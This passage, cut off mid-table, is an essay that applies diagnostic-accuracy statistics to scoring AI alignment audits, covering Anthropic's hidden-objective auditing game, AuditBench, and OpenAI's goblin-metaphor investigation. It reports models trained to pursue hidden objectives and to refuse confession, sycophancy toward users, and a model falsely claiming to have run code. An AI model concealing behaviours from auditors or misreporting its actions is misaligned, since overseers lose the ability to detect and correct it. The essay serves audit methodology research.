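# Imperfect reference standards in medical testing and in the validation of AI audits

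## How diagnostic tests and AI audits are scored

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how often a medical test gives the right result. Researchers give the same patients the new test and a more trusted procedure, then count how often the two agree. Errors in the trusted procedure can make this count misleading. If a biopsy needle misses a tumour, for example, a scan that correctly showed the tumour counts as a false positive. Biostatisticians call this the problem of an imperfect reference standard, and they have spent decades developing ways to score tests fairly despite it.

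Researchers who audit AI models face the same difficulty. To judge a method for explaining a model's odd or harmful habits, they must first decide whether the explanations it produces are correct. They know the correct explanation if they trained the habit into the model on purpose, but if it arose by accident, the best available explanation is usually the developer's, which may be wrong. The medical tools rely on assumptions about how references and tests go wrong, so their usefulness depends on whether those assumptions hold for audits.

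### The diagnostic accuracy study

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for accuracy studies, calls the test under evaluation the index test and the disease or condition it should detect the target condition. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. A gold standard is a reference standard that makes no errors. Medical papers often use "reference standard" and "gold standard" as synonyms, which hides the fact that most reference standards make errors.

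A British trial in men with suspected prostate cancer is an example. These men usually go straight to an ordinary biopsy, in which a doctor takes 10 to 12 tissue samples without knowing where in the prostate a tumour might be. Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of multi-parametric MRI and TRUS biopsy in prostate cancer (PROMIS)*, asked whether a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan could spare some of them a biopsy. In the trial, 576 men had the scan, the ordinary biopsy and a mapping biopsy, which samples the entire prostate every 5 mm. The scan was the index test and the mapping biopsy was the reference standard. The target condition was clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer above a set grade or at least 6 mm long in a tissue sample. The specialists who read each test did not know the results of the others.

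Every man falls into one of four cells.

| | Significant cancer on mapping biopsy | No significant cancer on mapping biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious scan | 213 (true positives) | 205 (false positives) | 418 |
| Unsuspicious scan | 17 (false negatives) | 141 (true negatives) | 158 |
| Total | 230 | 346 | 576 |

Three quantities follow from the column totals:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test calls positive: 213 / 230, or 93%.
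- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test calls negative: 141 / 346, or 41%.
- Prevalence is the share of all studied cases that have the condition: 230 / 576, or 40%.

The scan missed few significant cancers but raised many false alarms. The ordinary biopsy, scored against the same reference, missed more than half of the significant cancers and rarely raised a false alarm, with a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 96%. A patient who has just received a result will care more about the rows of the table, which show how often each result is correct. Of the 418 men with a suspicious scan, 213 had significant cancer, so the scan's positive predictive value was 51%. Predictive values change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

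Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had, and how a study defines its reference standard. Both measures also depend on the threshold for a positive result. In the prostate trial, radiologists scored each scan from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as suspicious. With a threshold of 4, the published counts would give a sensitivity and specificity of 78% each. Defining the target condition also involves choosing a threshold. Mapping biopsy found cancer of some kind in 71% of the men, significant cancer by the trial's main definition in 40%, and cancer of the higher grade in 10%.

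The reference test can also be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of mapping biopsy for significant cancer at 95%, and some of its misses showed up in the trial. In 13 men, the ordinary biopsy found significant cancer and the mapping biopsy did not. The researchers had decided in advance that the mapping biopsy would take precedence, so these men were counted as false positives of the ordinary biopsy. They were its only false positives. Its reported specificity was therefore 96% instead of 100% only because of these 13 men, even though a pathologist had seen significant cancer in their tissue.

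Counting the 13 men as having the disease would give the ordinary biopsy a specificity of exactly 100%, but only because its own positive results would then count as proof of disease. This is incorporation bias, in which a test's score is inflated because its own results are part of the reference standard. The trial's rule avoids this bias but probably mislabels some men.

Earlier studies of prostate MRI used worse reference standards. Some used the ordinary biopsy, which in this trial cleared 452 men, 119 of whom had significant cancer on mapping. Against that standard, a scan that flagged one of those 119 would have been counted as wrong. Other studies examined prostates that surgeons had removed. This gives a far better view of the tissue, but it is possible only for men who had already tested positive and chosen surgery. A systematic review that Ahmed and colleagues cite found MRI sensitivities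 from 58% to 96%. Differences in patients and scanners may explain part of that range, and differences in the reference standard probably do too.

*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a single test as an evaluation of the agreement between that test and the reference standard. This description is accurate because agreement with the reference equals accuracy only when the reference is a gold standard.

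### Alignment audits

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviours and objectives. Auditors may question the model at length, search its training data, or inspect its internal computations for signs of what causes a given answer. Each method can produce an account of the model that is plausible but false, so it matters how often these accounts are true.

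To score an AI audit, researchers usually build a model with a hidden behaviour they already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four other teams, who did not know how it had been trained. The organisers planted the objective so that they would have clear criteria for judging the auditors' answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did the same on a larger scale, releasing 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour.

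Testing an audit on models with planted behaviours resembles a case-control study, in which medical researchers recruit patients whose condition they already know, some with the disease and some without, and run the index test on both groups. The design is inexpensive and the labels are good, but Fierenz and colleagues caution that a study overestimates accuracy when it includes the more severe patients and leaves out those who are hard to diagnose. Planted behaviours could make an audit's measured accuracy too high or too low, since researchers can make the behaviour blatant or train the model to conceal it.

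Most of the behaviours that matter once a model is in use were not planted deliberately. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, its models' increasing use of goblin metaphors, which the company traced to a reward used in training a "Nerdy" personality. There was no record of the true cause against which to check that conclusion. If someone now tested a new auditing method on this case and used the company's conclusion as the reference, a method that identified a different cause would score lower whether or not the company was right.

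### From an open question to cases

The two fields line up as follows.

| Medicine | AI auditing |
|---|---|
| Patient | Case: one behaviour of one model, paired with one candidate cause |
| Disease | True cause of the behaviour |
| Laboratory test or scan (index test) | Auditing method |
| Biopsy (reference standard) | Developer's investigation, or the training record of a planted behaviour |

A laboratory test answers a yes-or-no question about a given patient, but an audit starts from an open question, such as "why does the model do this?", and the answer may be a paragraph of prose. Someone has to break the open question into smaller yes-or-no questions before the results can go into a two-by-two table.

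For example, the model in Anthropic's exercise had a habit of putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Suppose the people scoring an audit list three candidate causes. The model may have learned that reward models, the AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training, give high marks to recipes with chocolate. Its training data may have contained too many desserts. Or it may add chocolate for depth of flavour, which is roughly what the model replied when asked. Each pairing of the habit with a candidate cause is a case. The reward-model case is true, because the researchers trained the model that way, and the other two are false. An auditor who accepts the reward-model and flavour explanations and rejects the dessert explanation has scored one true positive, one false positive and one true negative. Over many behaviours and models, these results form a table like the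 one for prostate MRI, with a sensitivity, a specificity and a prevalence.

Whoever writes the list of candidates also influences the score. In an invented study, 20 behaviours have five candidates each, one of them true, which makes 100 cases and a prevalence of 20%. A method that accepts 16 of the 20 true candidates and 8 of the 80 false ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the organisers add five absurd candidates per behaviour and the method rejects them all, specificity rises to 96% and prevalence falls to 10%, though the method is no better than before. The false candidates should therefore be ones a competent auditor might believe.

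Omissions do a different kind of harm, because a true cause that nobody thought to list produces no case, and an audit method that misses it is not penalized. In a diagnostic study, a patient with an unsuspected disease is still included, so a test that misses the disease is still scored a false negative.

In some audit studies, the auditor proposes the causes, so the researchers don't have to write a list. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI auditor submit ten predictions per investigation and counted a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The success rate resembles a sensitivity, but it has no corresponding specificity because a success can include up to nine wrong predictions without lowering the score. In a real investigation, someone would have to follow up on all of them.

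Yes-or-no cases also do not record how much each cause contributes to a behaviour. A behaviour can have several causes, and OpenAI introduced its goblin finding by remarking that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour. The table can include several causes, since two cases about the same behaviour can both be true, but a method that finds only a minor cause gets the same credit as one that finds the main cause.

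One remedy is a cut-off, like the 6 mm of cancer in the prostate trial. The organisers could count a candidate as a cause only if the behaviour would be at most half as frequent without it. But causes combine in ways that tumours mostly do not. If either of two rewards would have produced the behaviour alone, removing one changes little, so neither counts as a cause under this rule. If the behaviour needed both, removing either one eliminates it, so each is scored as if it were the only cause. "The reward for the Nerdy personality" and "a reward that favoured creature metaphors" may also describe the same cause, so a scorer has to decide beforehand whether an auditor who gives the vaguer description has found it.

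Medicine has statistical methods for conditions with an intermediate class between diseased and healthy, and researchers could use them for partial causes in audits. But the better-known methods for imperfect references assume a condition is either present or absent, so it makes sense to start with the binary case, as long as the study fixes its cut-off and wording before any auditor starts work.

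### Four families of solutions

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, screened some 2,200 references for ways of coping with a missing or imperfect reference, and sorted the methods in 189 relevant articles into four groups. The journal version, by Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2009), in *A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies*, has the same four:

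- Impute or adjust: an acceptable reference exists but some patients never received it, so statisticians fill in the missing results or adjust the estimates for their absence.
- Correct: the preferred reference makes errors at a rate known from earlier research, and statisticians use that rate, together with information on whether the index test errs on the same patients, to correct the index test's score.
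- Construct: researchers combine several tests into one reference by a fixed rule (a composite reference standard), by the consensus of an expert panel, or by latent class analysis, a statistical model that treats the true condition as unobserved.
- Validate: researchers give up on sensitivity and specificity and examine whether the index test's results relate to other facts that matter, such as later illness or response to treatment.

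Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, updated the survey to February 2019 with 209 articles and changed some of its categories. They moved differential verification, in which patients who miss the main reference test get a lesser one instead, from the constructed references to the methods for missing results. They renamed the validation group "other methods" and added studies that report only how far two tests agree. They found 51 statistical methods for missing reference results but only seven for correcting an imperfect reference, and they note that clinical researchers have used only a small number of all these methods.

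The choice among the families depends on how far a study departs from the classical design. Rutjes and colleagues recommend imputing, correcting or constructing a reference when the departure is small, such as when few results are missing or when previous research has documented the reference's errors well. Where no acceptable reference exists, they consider it less fruitful to keep using sensitivity and specificity, and recommend validation instead. An audit of a planted behaviour is close to the classical design. An audit of an unplanned behaviour is about as far from it as a study can be if a single developer has investigated the behaviour only once, using methods whose error rate nobody has measured. Corrections that require a known error rate cannot be applied in that case, but a reference can still be constructed if several teams investigate the same behaviour by sufficiently different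 means.

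## Planted behaviours as the reference standard for audits

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, their training record is an imperfect reference standard for an audit, even though it looks like a gold standard. The record describes how they trained the model, but an audit examines how the model behaves, which may not be what they intended.

For the record to be free of errors, the training must have made the model show the planted behaviour. The model must also have no other odd behaviours, whether from this training or from before it, because an auditor who correctly reports one of them will get no credit. And the grader must be able to tell whether the auditor's account, usually a few sentences, describes the planted behaviour or only a similar one.

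### The 2025 auditing game

Training controls a model's behaviour more directly than it controls the reason for that behaviour. This was a problem for Anthropic's auditing game, because the organisers wanted to plant a specific reason, the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. A model that adds chocolate to recipes might have this objective, or it might only have learned to add chocolate.

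To distinguish a planted objective from a list of habits, the organisers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make and trained the model on documents describing all of them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors described only in a prompt. A version that had never seen the documents did this much less. This was good evidence, before any audit began, that the organisers had planted the objective.

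The four teams had to explain why the model ended its poems with stanzas about the poem itself, which was one of the five unrewarded habits, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. A team succeeded if it traced the habit to the reward models' errors and named more than 90% of the 52 behaviours. Three teams had the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its answers, and a sample of the training data. All three succeeded, making the decisive discovery after 1.5 to 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only chat with the model. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had not found the cause and had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

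Three successes out of four do not amount to a sensitivity of 75%, because all four teams studied the same model, so the game contains only one model with the condition. Two of the successful teams had also started as one team. One of its members solved the puzzle in 90 minutes on the first morning, and the organisers split the team so that colleagues who had not seen the solution could continue.

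All three teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main training dataset they received. One team first found them by searching for an invented person's name that happened to recur, a method that Anthropic considers unlikely to work in a real audit. An unplanned behaviour may have no document that explains it.

### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

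Two of the four copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained all 56 resulting models not to confess, using a weaker version of this training on one copy in each pair and a stronger version on the other.

The agent could chat with the model under study in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. In each set-up it audited every model 16 times, for a total of 896 audits. The agent gave up to ten descriptions per audit, and a second AI model then judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

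| What the agent could use | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text continuation in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat and results from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The most successful tool was text continuation, in which another AI model writes the openings of many documents and the model under study continues them outside the usual chat format. Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, made the agent perform worse than it did with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering often produced admissions of faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

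How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The agent succeeded in only 22.2% when the model learned from conversations and received the stronger training. In this harder group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

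The 58.0% for text continuation is therefore an average of very different results. The tool found the behaviour in 87% and 83% of audits in the two groups of document-trained models, which implies only about 31% for the conversation-trained ones. A benchmark with more conversation-trained models would have produced a much lower figure for the same tool. Detection rates also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

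The task in AuditBench is also easier than the one in the auditing game. AuditBench's agent has to identify a model's behaviour and what triggers it, whereas Anthropic's teams had to explain why the model behaved as it did. An agent can recognise flattery without knowing anything about the training that produced it. A high score on AuditBench is therefore evidence that a tool helps detect behaviours, but only weak evidence that it helps find their causes.

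### A sensitivity without a specificity

AuditBench's success rate resembles a sensitivity with no matching specificity, and the lack of a penalty for wrong guesses is only part of the reason. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent so at the start and reminded it as it worked. The researchers used the unmodified Llama as a comparison when they checked their planted models, but the published success rates include no audits of it. The 2025 game also had no model without the objective. Both studies filled in only the column of the two-by-two table for models with a planted behaviour, so neither can provide a specificity.

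An agent that never looked at the model could score well on this measure by always submitting the same ten of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. It would be right about 40 of the 56 models, a success rate of 71%, which is higher than any real tool achieved in the study. It would also report ten faults in a model that had none.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) included controls in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, and their results show why controls are needed. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For each model, they trained a control on the same prompts to always behave well. They then tried ten existing methods for getting a model to reveal a hidden behaviour, and an AI judge decided whether each response would convince a neutral auditor that the model had the behaviour. The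 controls' responses were as incriminating as those of the models with planted behaviours. Without controls, every incriminating response from a model with a planted behaviour would have looked like a successful detection.

AuditBench could add controls in two ways. The simpler is to run the same agent on the unmodified Llama without telling it that there is something to find. The other is to compare each list of ten descriptions with all 14 behaviours. For a model trained to flatter, flattery is a true case and the other 13 behaviours are false ones, so the 56 models would supply 56 true cases and 728 false ones. With this scoring, the agent that always submits the same ten behaviours has a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 29%, the same as random guessing. This method works only if the other 13 behaviours really are absent from each model.

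### Ten guesses and an AI judge

Allowing more guesses in an audit, like loosening the threshold of a medical test, raises sensitivity but produces more false alarms. AuditBench allows ten guesses, and its instructions encourage the agent to submit close to ten if it has evidence for them. If every audit produced ten guesses and each successful audit contained exactly one correct guess, the best tool's 58.0% success rate would mean that about 6% of its guesses were right. With chat alone, under 4% would be right.

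Whether a tool should be allowed ten guesses depends on how it will be used. A developer screening a model before release may find ten leads useful if one of them is good, but ten rival explanations are of little use to a developer who wants to know which part of the training to change. Reporting the success rates for one, three and ten guesses would let readers judge a tool for either purpose.

The published success rates also treat every verdict of the AI judge as correct. Suppose that the agent truly identifies the behaviour in a share *s* of audits. The judge accepts a list that contains a correct description with probability *a*, and it accepts a list that contains none with probability *b*. Then

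observed success rate = *a* × *s* + *b* × (1 − *s*)

and so *s* = (observed success rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If *a* were 95% and *b* were 10%, both invented values, the true rate for text continuation would be 56%, close to the observed 58.0%. The true rate for chat alone would be 30% instead of 35.5%, and for honesty steering 14% instead of 22.3%. Wrongly accepted lists inflate low scores the most, because a weak tool produces more wrong lists that the judge can accept.

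A judge that rarely errs on a single description can still have a *b* of 10%, because each list gives it up to ten chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepted one false description in a hundred, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly accept almost 10% of lists with ten false descriptions.

If the judge has the same error rates for every tool and accepts correct lists more often than incorrect ones, its errors shrink the gaps between the tools' scores but don't change their ranking. The ranking can change if one tool leads the agent to write broader descriptions than another, because the judge is more likely to mistake a broad description for a match.

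This kind of mistake is easy to make with several of AuditBench's behaviours. Flattering users, deferring to their errors and encouraging their emotional attachment are all ways of pleasing them, so "the model is sycophantic" partly describes each one. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Some agents described this directly in their summaries but called it sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Counting these answers as misses seems right, but a slightly more lenient judge might have accepted them.

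The instructions also leave some doubt about what counts as a correct finding. The agent is told that a finding earns credit only if it names both the behaviour and what activates it. The judge is told to assess whether a description captures the "core behavioral pattern or constraint", and its instructions do not mention the trigger. Suppose an agent reports that a model gives overly positive feedback but fails to notice that the model does so only for Anthropic researchers. This finding fails under the agent's instructions, but the judge might reasonably accept it.

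Researchers could measure these errors by having people re-mark a random sample of the lists without knowing which tool the agent had used. Their verdicts would give estimates of *a* and *b* for each tool, if the people are more reliable than the judge. The organisers of the 2025 game mostly avoided this problem because their rule mainly required counting. The exact cut-off of 90% hardly affected the result, since a team that had found the documents could easily complete the list.

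### Whether the behaviour is there

If the training fails to install a behaviour, the model is labelled positive when it is really negative, and an auditor who correctly finds nothing is scored as a false negative. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this by giving each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and having an AI model score the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified Llama did. This rules out a complete failure of the training, but a model could pass by showing the behaviour only slightly more often.

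Kane and colleagues set a higher bar. They wanted to test a new auditing method, which consists of briefly retraining a small part of a model on examples of a behaviour to see whether the model picks it up unusually fast. For this they needed planted models whose behaviour was beyond doubt. They therefore screened 13 AuditBench models against two criteria that they had registered in advance:

- On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it in more than 50% of responses.
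- The model also had to show it more often than the unmodified model did, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to exceed 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 models met both criteria. The six that failed included the models trained to flatter users, to promote themselves, to defer to mistaken users and to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The screening shows that researchers cannot assume a recipe for planting behaviours will work equally well on every model, so they need to measure the behaviour in the models they actually audit. It does not show that almost half of AuditBench's labels are false, because the 13 models were versions built on Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model than the Llama behind the success rates above, and a model can fail the criteria and still have the behaviour. A model that favours Russia in 30% of relevant answers,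 for example, has a real and worrying bias. The 50% rule is a cut-off for the target condition, like the 6 mm of cancer in the prostate trial. A study that kept only the models above it would be left with the more blatant cases and would probably report a higher sensitivity.

A model could also fail the second criterion because the unmodified model already shows the planted behaviour. Flattery is a likely example, since many ordinary chatbots flatter their users to some degree. In the Llama version of AuditBench, the agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion using chat alone. The planting may have made these behaviours conspicuous, or the agent might have reported them in the unmodified Llama too, in which case some of its successes had nothing to do with the planting. Auditing the unmodified model would show which explanation is correct.

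### Whether anything else is there

Models with planted behaviours often have other peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the quirks Llama already had, so the agent may report real problems that nobody planted. They also found and corrected a training-data error that had made some models write the user's next message. The three retrained models they checked for further side effects sometimes invented facts, went off topic or produced inappropriate content. In the 2025 game, many of the invented documents were set in 2025, and the model came to treat that as the current year. Two teams spent time investigating this. It was a real effect of the training, but under the grading rule they got no credit for finding it.

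These extra behaviours have little effect on measured sensitivity, because an agent with ten guesses can report several of them and still succeed. They affect measured specificity more, because a grader who relies on the training record will count each one reported as a false alarm. The record is good evidence that a model has the planted behaviour, but poor evidence that it has no others. For AuditBench, researchers would therefore have to test each model for the 13 behaviours it is not supposed to have before treating those as false cases.

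Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose testing for the planted behaviour and also checking that the model keeps the original's general abilities and that its written reasoning and internal activity look like the original's. They also check that the behaviour disappears when its supposed trigger is removed, which matters for any study of causes. For example, a medical model that recommends a low dose to every Asian patient seems to be biased by race, but race is not the cause if the model recommends a low dose to everyone.

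One of their examples comes from an existing collection of models that follow a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained one of these models to give one-word answers, and it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from the collection on the same rules by a different method, and most of the lost abilities returned. An auditor learns little from questioning the original version because the training destroyed the model's ability to explain itself, so it would be unfair to count the failure against questioning as an auditing method.

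Wang and colleagues then audited 163 medical models, each with a planted bias about the patient's sex, age or race. All showed their bias often enough to count as successfully planted, but some had kept more of the original model's abilities than others. Among the models with a racial bias, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, both in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.34) and to a tool that reads internal activity (0.49). Among the models with a bias about sex, those that had kept more conversational ability revealed less to the same tool (−0.40).

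These correlations are moderate and do not prove that the damage changed what the auditor could find. But because their signs are opposite, researchers cannot adjust a score by assuming that damaged models are easier to audit, or that they are harder. Researchers also do not know which way of planting behaviours most resembles how unplanned behaviours arise. Until they do, reporting sensitivity separately for each training method is more informative than averaging over all of them.

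## Evidence for the causes of unplanned behaviours

When a behaviour arises by accident, there is no record of its cause, so the reference standard has to be a later investigation. Many researchers avoid such behaviours for this reason. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied 108 models with planted misbehaviour because the truth about natural misbehaviour is often unknown and other influences on it are hard to control.

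Some investigations are nonetheless good enough to serve as a reference. The strongest include an experiment, in which investigators remove the suspected cause, retrain the model in otherwise the same way, and check whether the behaviour is gone. The weakest show only that a behaviour and its suspected cause occur together, which can have many explanations when a company changes many things between models.

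### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's account of why its models used the word "goblin" so often includes no experiment that changed only the suspected reward. The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen a few of each. Since GPT-5.1's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

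Part of such a rise could come from the users, because how often a model mentions goblins depends heavily on what people ask. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The word "goblin" appeared in about 2 per 100,000 responses to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged", and in about 79 per 100,000 responses to a request for a scene with Godzilla and some video-game characters. If ChatGPT's users had started asking for more fantasy stories, the number of goblin mentions would have risen without any change in the model.

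When goblin mentions rose again after the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that added instructions for the model to be playful. These responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly.

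Most of the goblins appeared with the personality setting, but that doesn't show that training caused them. The instructions might produce goblins by themselves, since they called for "playful use of language". People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more than other users.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a score, or reward, for each. OpenAI got its evidence about training by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

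Both sets of answers addressed the same tasks, so a difference in topic cannot explain this result. The result is good evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins, whether it favoured the word itself or a playful style in which goblins are common. It is weaker evidence of how much the reward mattered, because 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, not the size of the difference. OpenAI says that this reward stood out but gives no corresponding figures for its other rewards.

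A third of the mentions of goblins appeared outside the Nerdy personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and the company concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to those without them. It suggested that the habit may have spread through reused outputs, since developers often use a model's outputs as examples for later training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of both creatures. Further checks showed that the model had developed the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

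Mentions of goblins would rise in parallel if the habit had spread, but also if something else in the training, such as a second reward, encouraged them in both settings. Later events don't show which explanation is right. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this mainly confirms that the setting had been producing many of them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI points out that it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Reused examples or an undiscovered cause could explain the increase.

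OpenAI could have separated these explanations by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with the original Nerdy reward and one with a version that gave no credit for creature words. If goblins had become equally common in both copies, the reward was not the cause. If they had become common only in the first copy, both with and without the Nerdy instructions, the reward was the cause and the habit had spread beyond responses given under those instructions. If they had become common in the first copy only when the instructions were present, the goblins in ordinary responses must have had another cause. Training two more copies without the reused examples that contained creatures would have shown how much the reuse added. OpenAI would have needed to repeat each run, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance.

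Retraining would also measure the size of the effect. If goblins appeared, say, 70% less often in ordinary responses without the reward, the reward would count as a cause under a rule that requires that removing it at least halves the behaviour's frequency. OpenAI's actual remedy cannot provide this number because the company both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the goblins disappear from later models, it will be hard to tell which change mattered more.

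Anyone scoring an auditing method on the goblins should therefore treat them as two behaviours. The reward is very probably a cause of the goblins in Nerdy responses. It is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of those in ordinary responses, so an auditor who proposes a different cause there should not yet lose credit. It would also be unfair to test Codex this way, because Codex helped to find the reward and scoring it against OpenAI's conclusion would produce incorporation bias.

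### The invented user messages in AuditBench

The AuditBench models that wrote the user's next message are a much better documented case. After auditing the first version of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI judge search 11,060 transcripts for odd behaviour they had not planted. In 2,240 of the transcripts (20.3%), the model finished its answer and then made up a reply from the user. Of these, 2,235 came from models given the stronger version of the training against confession.

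The data for that training pairs good responses to imitate with bad ones to avoid. The researchers found that, on average, 11.2% of the pairs contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. All of these errors were in the good responses, so the training had been teaching the models to write user messages.

Sheshadri and colleagues then corrected the data, retrained every affected model and repeated all their experiments. They checked the correction on the worst-affected model, the one that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, by collecting 200 responses to each of 20 prompts. Half the prompts came from transcripts in which the fault had appeared. An AI classifier found invented user messages in 66.3% of the responses before the correction and flagged 0.6% afterwards. The researchers inspected the responses flagged after the correction and found that they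 were false alarms. The unmodified Llama and a copy with the weaker training showed no sign of the fault.

This is about as close to a gold standard as an investigation of an unplanned behaviour can come. The researchers could explain directly how the data produced the fault, the fault was almost entirely confined to models trained on that data, and it disappeared when they corrected the data and trained again. They measured the rates before and after in only one model, but a fall from two thirds of responses to none is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because of the retraining, the label is also independent of the AI judge that first noticed the problem, unlike OpenAI's conclusion about the goblins.

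If the researchers kept the faulty models, other teams could use them to test auditing methods. The behaviour is unplanned, its cause is known, and the corrected models could serve as controls. However, the test would be easy for an auditor with access to the training data. Unlike the goblins, this behaviour has an obvious source, and anyone who reads enough of the pairs will see user messages in the wrong place.

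In the same scan, the judge flagged other odd behaviours that did not meet this standard. When the researchers collected about 17,000 new responses from the affected models, none of these behaviours appeared in even 1% of the responses. They may have been random slips, and researchers can't assign a cause to a behaviour that doesn't reappear.

Another fault in AuditBench has an explanation that nobody seems to have tested. According to *Your model organisms might be fried*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the smaller Qwen models, trained to defer to users, correctly used the separate section for reasoning before answering only 56% of the time. The original Qwen did so every time. AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained the Qwen models in a chat format without such a section, which "probably explains" the problem. The explanation is plausible, and the developers know the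 training best, but it remains an informed guess until someone retrains the model in the original format. Scoring an auditing method against this explanation would therefore measure how well the method agrees with the developers' guess.

### Behaviours that nobody has found

A reference standard also needs cases where the claim being tested is false, since specificity is measured on those cases. For unplanned behaviours, these are harder to establish than true cases, because one convincing transcript can show that a model sometimes does something, but no number of transcripts without the behaviour can prove that it never does.

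The problem affects the tests of limited-parameter finetuning, the method that Kane and colleagues proposed for detecting hidden behaviours. To apply it, an auditor first writes or generates a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour. The auditor then trains the model on them for 100 steps, but lets the training change only a random fraction *p* of the adjustable parameters. An AI judge scores how strongly the model now shows the behaviour, and the auditor divides this score by the one that the model reaches when training can change all of them:

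recovered elicitability = score with a fraction *p* trained / score with everything trained

The method assumes that a model that already has the behaviour somewhere needs only a small push to show it openly, whereas a model without it has to learn it from scratch. A ratio near 1 at a small *p* is therefore a positive result if other models or behaviours give a much lower ratio. The method can detect a behaviour but does not identify its cause or trigger.

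Kane and colleagues tried the method on two unplanned behaviours as well as on models with planted ones. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. The labels in these tests came from several sources.

| Model and behaviour | Label | Basis for the label |
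|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: distress | Present | Earlier researchers had produced it |
| Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1: distress | Absent | The same researchers had not found it |
| Gemma 3: answering English questions in Greek; constant references to birds | Absent | No reason to expect it |
| Qwen3.6: claiming to have run code | Present | A large prompt search had found it |
| Qwen3.6: angry outbursts; recommending hard drugs | Absent | The same search had not found it |

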